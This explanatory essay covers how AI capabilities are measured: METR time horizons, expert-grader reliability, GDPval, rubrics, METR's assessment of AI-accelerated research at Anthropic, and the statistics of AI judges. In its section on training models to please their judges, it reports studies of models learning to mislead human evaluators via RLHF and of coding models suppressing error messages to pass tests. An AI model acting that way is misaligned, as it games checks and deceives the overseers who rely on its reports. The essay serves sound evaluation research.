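METR can save money by estimating how long a task would take instead of timing anyone. The effect on the results depends on the kind of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task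 that many people fail is longer than the times from successful attempts indicate. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error distorts the trend only if it changes with task length. Suppose experts estimate the length of short tasks correctly but overestimate long ones by a factor of two. The horizons of old models would be right, those of new models would be twice as long as they should be, and the chart would show one doubling too many. At 131 days per doubling, that is more than four months of progress that didn't happen. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this kind, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks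 to stronger people.

METR (2026) also proposes a measure that requires no task lengths, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimates how much each dollar spent on human engineers or on agents speeds up training, and looks for the point where the two curves cross. By its very rough estimate, a further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. A stronger model can always train the network faster, so this measure should saturate later than a list of pass-or-fail tasks. But it works only where a program can measure quality as a number, such as the training time in a speedrun.

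### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, an increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. These are equal progress only if tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time their length doubles, as METR's curve assumes. In their October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption against METR's data.

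They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Over most of the range the curve was close to a straight line, as METR had assumed. But between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A slight improvement can therefore carry a model across the flat stretch and greatly lengthen its horizon.

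To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' estimated horizons moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. These AI models are now old, so the re-analysis changes how to read the early part of the chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

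Their statistical model also gives each AI an ability score with no unit. When they rescaled and plotted these scores, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of models' ability on this suite of tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

The labels matter more for tasks that take days or weeks. The existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones will stay on the line. If difficulty were flat between one day and one week, a small improvement would take a model from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon and look like a breakthrough. If difficulty rose steeply there, real progress would look like stagnation. Evaluators can detect either case with the kind of plot Nguyen and Fithian propose, but only after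 building a good number of long tasks and running many models on them.

### Passing the tests and being usable

The time horizon also depends on how a program scores success. METR has twice compared such scoring with human judgment. In the earlier comparison, described in *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent tasks from software projects, picked one attempt at each task at random, and had people judge whether a project could accept the change without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of failure, including inadequate testing and missing or incorrect core features. METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions on how to test and submit its work, so it is unlikely that the agent failed simply because it didn't know what people expected. METR reports that the agent performed substantially worse when people judged the whole change than when success was based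 on the tests.

In the 2026 comparison, the project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Rejections can shorten a time horizon by a larger percentage than the share of passing work rejected. If reviewers accept 70% of the passing work from the model with a four-hour horizon, whatever the task length, the model has to pass the tests 71% of the time (odds of 2.5 to 1) for half of its work to be acceptable. On the round-number curve, it reaches those odds on tasks of 1.6 hours. If reviewers accept only half of its passing work, no task is short enough, because even a model that always passed would only just reach 50%.

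A constant rejection rate would lower every horizon on the chart without changing how quickly horizons double, but a rate that rises with task length would also slow the growth. SpecBench gives some reason to expect a rising rate, since the gap between its visible and hidden tests grew with program length.

### METR's November 2026 report

On 20 November 2026, METR published its successor to the saturated chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the skills that matter for automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the report. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving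 exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

The longer tasks restore the failures that METR needs to locate a horizon. They also make the result depend more on estimated task lengths, and estimates that become less accurate as tasks get longer would distort the trend.

The judgement tasks depart further from the original method, because no program can score them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. This takes a lot of judgement, because a good evaluation has to separate strong models from weak ones, resist shortcuts and measure something that matters. Human designers often fail at this, as the faults in published benchmarks show.

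According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements give very different impressions, but they are compatible if METR's bar is lower than "a colleague would actually use this". METR's own ratings are the better guide to change over time. By those ratings, models have improved a lot in one year and now perform at about the minimum standard. Because the rating is borderline, slightly stricter reviewers could have put the same designs below the bar.

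METR's ratings are experts' forecasts of how well an evaluation will work. Reviewers can't be sure an evaluation distinguishes between models until somebody has built it and run several models on it, and it may take years to find out whether it measures something important.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task comes close to testing judgement alone, because the model doesn't have to produce anything. But the standard for a good score almost has to come from other people's assessments, so a model that disagreed with them for a good reason would lose as many marks as one that had misunderstood the argument.

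Neither task gives a doubling time, because ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank results but don't measure how many times better one is than another. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

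### Horizons inside AI companies

AI companies can also learn how models do on messy work by looking at the tasks their own employees assign to them. In the same week as METR's report, OpenAI said that its models do less well on these tasks than on the easier and more verifiable ones in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Anthropic has published less, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

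Naam compares 80% horizons. For September 2026, an extrapolation of METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam uses the extrapolated horizons of the same models that the companies measured.

These differences are still enormous, but they count more against the forecasts than against METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, and it is well beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its suite. METR had also said that horizons would vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a factor of 33 is within that range.

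An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length fail, either because they are impossible or because the employee rejects work that a program would pass. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and on the round-number curve its 80% horizon shrinks to a quarter of its original length. If 19% fail, the horizon shrinks to a twentieth, and if 20% fail, the model has no 80% horizon.

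So if a little over 19% of a model's work failed for such reasons, its internal horizon could be 33 times shorter even if it were as capable on long tasks as METR's chart implies. Knowing this doesn't help the employee who needs four usable results out of five, but a developer who wants to lengthen the internal horizon should find out why the short tasks fail before training the model on longer ones.

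## How reliable expert judgement is

When no program can score a piece of work, evaluators have to ask an expert, as METR did when its own researchers rated AI-designed evaluations. Evaluators usually have no answer key to show how often the expert is right, but they can measure how often two experts give the same verdict. Under some strong assumptions, this rate of agreement is enough to estimate each expert's accuracy.

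### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no questions without consulting each other, and each has the same chance *p* of being right on every question. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

If two experts agree on 71% of the questions, each is right about 82% of the time. This assumes that experts do better than guessing, because two experts who were each right only 18% of the time would agree just as often. If p is the probability that each expert is right, a majority of three such experts is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%.

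| Two experts agree | One expert is right | A majority of three is right | Two experts are right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

An evaluator can get the same result as a majority of three experts by calling in the third only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree on 71% of questions, this takes an average of 2.29 verdicts per question instead of three.

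These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are easy enough that every expert gets them right. Two experts who agree on 71 questions in total then agree on only 31 of the other 60, barely more than they would by chance. Each expert is right on about 75 of the 100 questions and a majority of three on about 78, so the extra experts add very little.

A shared bias does more damage. Suppose every expert makes the same mistake on 20 of the 100 questions, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbook. If each is right on about three-quarters of the other 80, two experts will still agree on 71 questions. But each expert is now right on only 61 of the 100, and a majority vote of three is right on 69. Adding more experts cannot raise the majority's score above 80.

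The agreement rate is 71% in all three cases, so evaluators can't use it to tell which case applies. To find shared mistakes, they have to include some questions whose answers they know from another source.

Some questions also have no right answer. If graders choose between two colour schemes for a brochure, 71% agreement means only that many of them share the same taste. A larger panel would measure how common that taste is but would not make the verdict more correct.

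### Professionals grading professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then chose the mainly computer-based occupations in each with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and some take weeks.

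For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI asked other professionals in the same occupation to compare the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

The graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, but they could also declare a tie, which the formula above doesn't allow for. If one grader preferred the model's work and another called it a tie, Patwardhan and colleagues counted that as half an agreement. Two people choosing among the three verdicts at random, with equal chances, would score 56% on this measure, compared with 50% for two people guessing at yes-or-no questions. The estimate that each grader is right 82% of the time is therefore rough and probably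 a little too high.

The best model in the paper was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. That result dates from October 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now.

Evaluators can replace the human work in the benchmark with a stronger model's once models outperform people, so Patwardhan and colleagues consider its lack of an upper limit an advantage. But grading mistakes still limit the win rate a model can reach. If graders pick the better work 82% of the time, a model that did better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and one that did better on 90% of tasks would win 76%. Grading errors, like wrong answer keys, shrink the measured difference between two strong models.

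A model far better than the professionals would probably exceed this limit, because large differences are easier to see than small ones. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, which fits this explanation. Replacing the human baseline with a stronger model would bring back the close comparisons that graders find hardest. The benchmark could then keep running indefinitely while its individual verdicts stayed unreliable.

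The grading was also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who preferred one company could sometimes have guessed which work was that company's and favoured it.

Presentation also affected the verdicts. GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated accurately more often than most of its rivals, but it lost mainly because of formatting. When OpenAI added instructions for GPT-5 to check the layout and correctness of its documents, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting is part of the job when a client has ordered a slide deck, but a grader who spends an hour on a seven-hour task will immediately notice text running off a slide and may never find the wrong formula in the spreadsheet behind it.

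### Turning one verdict into many

A rubric replaces a broad question, such as whether a reply to a patient is good, with a list of narrower ones. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, uses rubrics. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), physicians created them. A language model then checks each answer against them.

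Suppose somebody writes that they have had chest pain spreading to their left arm for twenty minutes. A physician might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance now, 4 for explaining that this could be a heart attack, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language. A reply that says only "Call an ambulance now" earns 13 of the 20 points, or 65%. A friendly reply that meets the other three criteria but recommends seeing a doctor tomorrow earns 10, or 50%.

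That difference is too small, since the person could die if they follow the second reply. The physician can correct this by subtracting 10 points for advice to wait, which lowers the second reply's score to zero. Choosing the weights is therefore as much a medical judgement as choosing the criteria. An average over thousands of conversations can also hide a few dangerous replies. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

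Rubrics make graders agree more often, because two people can usually agree on whether a reply mentions an ambulance. But this agreement only shows that they read the reply the same way. If the physician who wrote the rubric left out something important, graders who follow it will all miss it. To check the rubric itself, its developers would have to ask other physicians to write their own criteria for the same conversation, or to judge the replies without a rubric, and then compare the results.

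Developers can also use rubric scores to train models, as Xiaomi did for office tasks. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a rubric gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a question even if none of its attempts is perfect.

But the model also learns from whatever the rubric leaves out. Suppose an extra paragraph has a one-in-five chance of satisfying a 4-point criterion, and the rubric doesn't penalise length. Adding the paragraph gains 0.8 points on average, so training will tend to make replies longer, even though a frightened person needs a short one. Subtracting 1 point for each unnecessary paragraph would remove the incentive, if somebody noticed the problem and could define "unnecessary".

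One physician's unusual preferences do limited harm here, because other physicians' rubrics will often offset them. But a preference or omission that most of the physicians share will shape the model consistently. Gupta and Joshi found that the pattern of mistakes in a reward matters more than their number, and this should apply to rubrics as well. As with the hospital's tests, evaluating the trained model with rubrics written by the same physicians would not reveal these shared preferences and omissions.

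### Rating ideas before and after trying them

The best way to test expert judgement is to compare it with what happens later. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) did this for research ideas. In an earlier blind study, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some by the model, and reviewers rated the resulting work.

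The AI ideas lost more than the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses the study as an example of how research questions develop, gives the changes in average rating:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

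Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The human ideas' lead could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that they were better. It gives stronger evidence that the AI ideas' apparent advantage disappeared.

Si and colleagues concluded that the cause lay in the ideas and in how people had judged them. They ruled out that the researchers had changed the ideas while carrying them out, and that the reviewers were judging something different the second time. Reviewers often have to guess whether a proposal will work, but they can look at the experiments once the research is finished.

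The way the AI ideas were selected may explain part of the drop. The system generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the top-ranked candidates favours ideas that look better than they are. If real merit and the ranker's errors vary equally, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate will be error. The experts who wrote the human ideas did not select them from thousands of attempts.

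This doesn't quite explain why human reviewers were also too optimistic, because the ranker was an AI. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, the ideas it overrated should have looked ordinary to them. The explanation works only if the reviewers shared some of the ranker's biases, such as overrating unusual combinations of methods or confident descriptions.

The human ideas kept nearly the same average ratings on three of the four measures, but this doesn't show that reviewers could tell which ideas would work. If they had overrated half of them and underrated the other half by the same amount, the averages would not have changed. The second set of ratings also came from experts, who had better evidence but could still be wrong about whether a method would matter in five years.

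*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers. This avoids rating individual proposals and could reveal, for example, that models keep returning to a few popular themes. But an idea can be typical of published research and still fail, so the comparison doesn't replace trying the ideas out.

### Training models to please their judges

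Reviewers are more likely to overrate work if its author has learned what they like. Developers often use a reward model to train AI models on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that such training could make people worse at spotting a model's errors, as the model learned to persuade them even when it was wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects an evaluation. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%, and 20% of the approved answers are wrong. After training, the model is still right 60% of the time, but people now approve 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The approval rate rises to 71%, which looks like progress, but 28% of the approved answers are now wrong.

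Agreement between evaluators may not reveal the problem either, because evaluators who make the same mistake agree with each other. If three in ten evaluators fall for a wrong answer, two chosen at random will give the same verdict 58% of the time. If the answer becomes so persuasive that nine in ten fall for it, two chosen at random will agree 82% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with perfect rewards, given only for correct answers in a question-answering task and only for programs that passed every test in a programming task. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model had learned to find the right answer without learning to explain it well, so evaluators often marked correct answers "unsure".

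For a developer, "unsure" is a better verdict than mistaken approval, because it shows that the answer still needs checking. But it leaves the developer with correct work that people can't recognise as correct. Rewarding good explanations would help evaluators follow the answer, but it could also bring back the original problem of rewarding the model for sounding convincing.

Later studies have found related problems when something other than human approval rewards a model or selects its outputs. Training against tests led Xiaomi's coding models to suppress error messages, and people overrated the tournament-winning AI ideas that Si and colleagues studied. Keeping human graders out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge the results correctly.

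### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a higher-stakes expert judgement, after investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and by how much. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation plausibly explains the speedup. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone outside the company to oversee.

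The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

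METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the index.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
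| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is less reassuring than it looks. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The lower and higher estimates come partly from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also close to saturation.

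The figure of 1.4 has at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own scores indicated, which would make the later increase look too large. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison than they are. Choosing between these explanations takes expert judgement, because the scores fit both.

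Deciding how much of the acceleration came from AI is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is right, AI raised the pace of progress by 72% on the main estimate, 8% on the lowest estimate in the table and 152% on the highest.

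The interviews did not settle what caused the speedup. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

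METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the survey's wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Also, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

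Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, takes the polls more seriously because a separate calculation gives a similar figure. Progress depends partly on computing power, whose growth didn't speed up, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas also become harder to find.

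The match with the polls is interesting but not strong confirmation. METR's lower estimates make it plausible that algorithmic progress sped up by only 1.5 times, and the same squaring would then give 2.25 instead of 4 to 9. Cotra also acknowledges that the true figure could be well above or below 10. Still, the calculation shows that a 12-fold speedup for individual researchers and a two-fold speedup for the company could both be true.

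Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, and it wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

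Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that METR was allowed to publish only part of its argument and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but the redacted evidence was also ambiguous. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, about which both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

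The agreement formula also assumes independent experts, which the members of the METR team were not. Most, though not all, accepted the estimate of about two, but they had seen the same documents, interviewed the same people and presumably discussed the evidence with one another. If Anthropic's records were misleading, several members could have reached the same wrong conclusion. A second team with the same access and no knowledge of METR's answer would provide a better test, especially if it could also choose its own evidence.

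METR disclosed some reasons to be cautious about its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Mowshowitz notes, however, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Its conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

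The assessment also showed how much a company's wording can matter near a threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from that version's numbers that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

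In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but the company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

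Part of this disagreement will become easier to resolve as Anthropic releases newer models, because outside researchers can test whether the faster trend continues. Saturated benchmarks will make this harder. Researchers will not be able to tell from public scores how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI.

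## How far AI judges can extend a small set of human labels

Expert verdicts like those in GDPval are too expensive to collect for every output. An AI judge can grade the same work far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Evaluators therefore often have the judge grade every output and people grade a small random sample of them, then use the sample to correct the judge's overall figure. The usual methods treat the human labels as correct, although experts also make mistakes.

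### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers. People check a sample and find that the judge accepts 90% of the right answers (its true positive rate) and 30% of the wrong ones (its false positive rate). The 80% is then a mixture of the two, and solving for the share of right answers gives:

true rate = (judged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

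The corrected estimate here is (80 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 83%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The raw 80% was close only because the judge's mistakes nearly cancelled out. If the model were right half the time, the same judge would accept 60% of the model's answers.

In practice, evaluators know the two error rates only roughly. An error of 5 percentage points in either one changes the answer:

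| True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30% | 83% |
| 85% | 30% | 91% |
| 95% | 30% | 77% |
| 90% | 25% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | 82% |

The true positive rate matters more in this example because most of the answers are right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

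[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

Here *θ* is the true rate, *q* the judged rate, *s* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The judge grades *M* outputs, and people label *n*₁ right answers and *n*₀ wrong ones. Grading more outputs with the judge shrinks only the first term. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, *s* − *f* is small and all three terms grow.

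Suppose people label 240 answers and find 200 right and 40 wrong. Even if the AI judge graded unlimited answers, the estimate of the model's accuracy, corrected for the judge's errors, would be 83% with a margin of error of about 7 points. The human labels alone would give the same 83% with a margin of 4.7 points. The correction does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge and doesn't use what they show directly about the model.

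Correcting an AI judge's verdicts with human labels often takes at least as many labels as plain random sampling. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The correction would have needed fewer human labels than random sampling in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it would have saved no labels in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as random sampling. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

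Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also makes it harder to certify that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test with at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails too often. Suppose a model may fail on at most 25% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 30% of acceptable answers. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, a model with a true failure rate of about 13% has an even chance of passing. That rate would be 24% if the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, and 18% if they used the 100 human labels without the judge. Adding this judge therefore makes the test stricter than using the human labels alone, though a better judge would make it less strict.

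Evaluators can try to save labels by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for others. Suppose a second model is right only 75% of the time, but its mistakes are so convincing that the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge then accepts 82.5% of the second model's answers, and correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the first model gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5%. The second model appears better than the first, at 83%, when it is actually worse.

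Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted right answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B 38 points more often than wrong ones. For answers from Gemma 3 12B, the difference was only 9 points. One biology comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Evaluators need human labels for each model to check whether sharing error rates is safe, and collecting those labels removes much of the saving.

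### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It doesn't need the judge's error rates:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of all the answers. In the sample, people accept 86% and the judge accepts 84%. The estimate is 80 + (86 − 84) = 82%. This is lower than 86% because the judge accepted a larger share of the sample than of all the answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more good answers than usual. Adding the difference between the two sample rates corrects for a judge that is too lenient or too strict. The evaluators don't need to know why the judge errs, but they do have to draw the sample at random from the outputs they want to measure.

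With a poor judge, this correction can add more noise than it removes. Evaluators can prevent this by giving the judge a weight *w*, so that the estimate becomes 86 + *w* × (80 − 84). A weight of 1 gives the 82% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones.

With unlimited judged data and the best weight on the judge's verdicts, a set of human labels gives as precise an estimate as a set 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) times as large would give without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The verdicts predict a share *r*² of the variation in the human labels, and the judged data removes the uncertainty from that share. Only more human labels can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

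| Correlation *r* | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.71 | About 500 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.95 | About 98 |

The judge in the first example has a correlation of 0.56, so its verdicts make 240 human labels as useful as about 350 and reduce the margin of error from 4.7 points to 3.9. The judge helps a little here, although it made the estimate worse under the error-rate correction.

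Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better with the same data. Evaluators can still do somewhat better by accepting a little bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimate them separately for verdicts at different confidence levels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried, and it helped most when there were few human labels.

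Sometimes a judge isn't necessary. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then had simulated auditors check a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points. Plain random sampling would have needed about a quarter more labels to do as well. The grouping helps even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

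Even measuring a judge's correlation with people takes human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by choosing which outputs people grade. It looks for a subset on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does on the full set. This took 32.5% fewer labels than random selection and saved up to $1,042 on one medical dataset, which is only about two hours of an oncologist's time at the highest rate the paper cites, $500 an hour.

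### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then *r*² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many outputs it grades. The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample and an unbiased estimate.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge also gets 90 of its 100 verdicts right. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all rejections of right answers. Even then, half of the 20 answers it rejects are right. In this best case *r*² is 0.44, and the judge makes a set of human labels as useful as a set 1.8 times its size. As the model and judge both improve, this multiplier approaches 2 but never reaches it.

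If the judge makes its 10 mistakes by accepting all the wrong answers, it accepts every answer. It still agrees with people 90% of the time, but it saves no human labels. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge.

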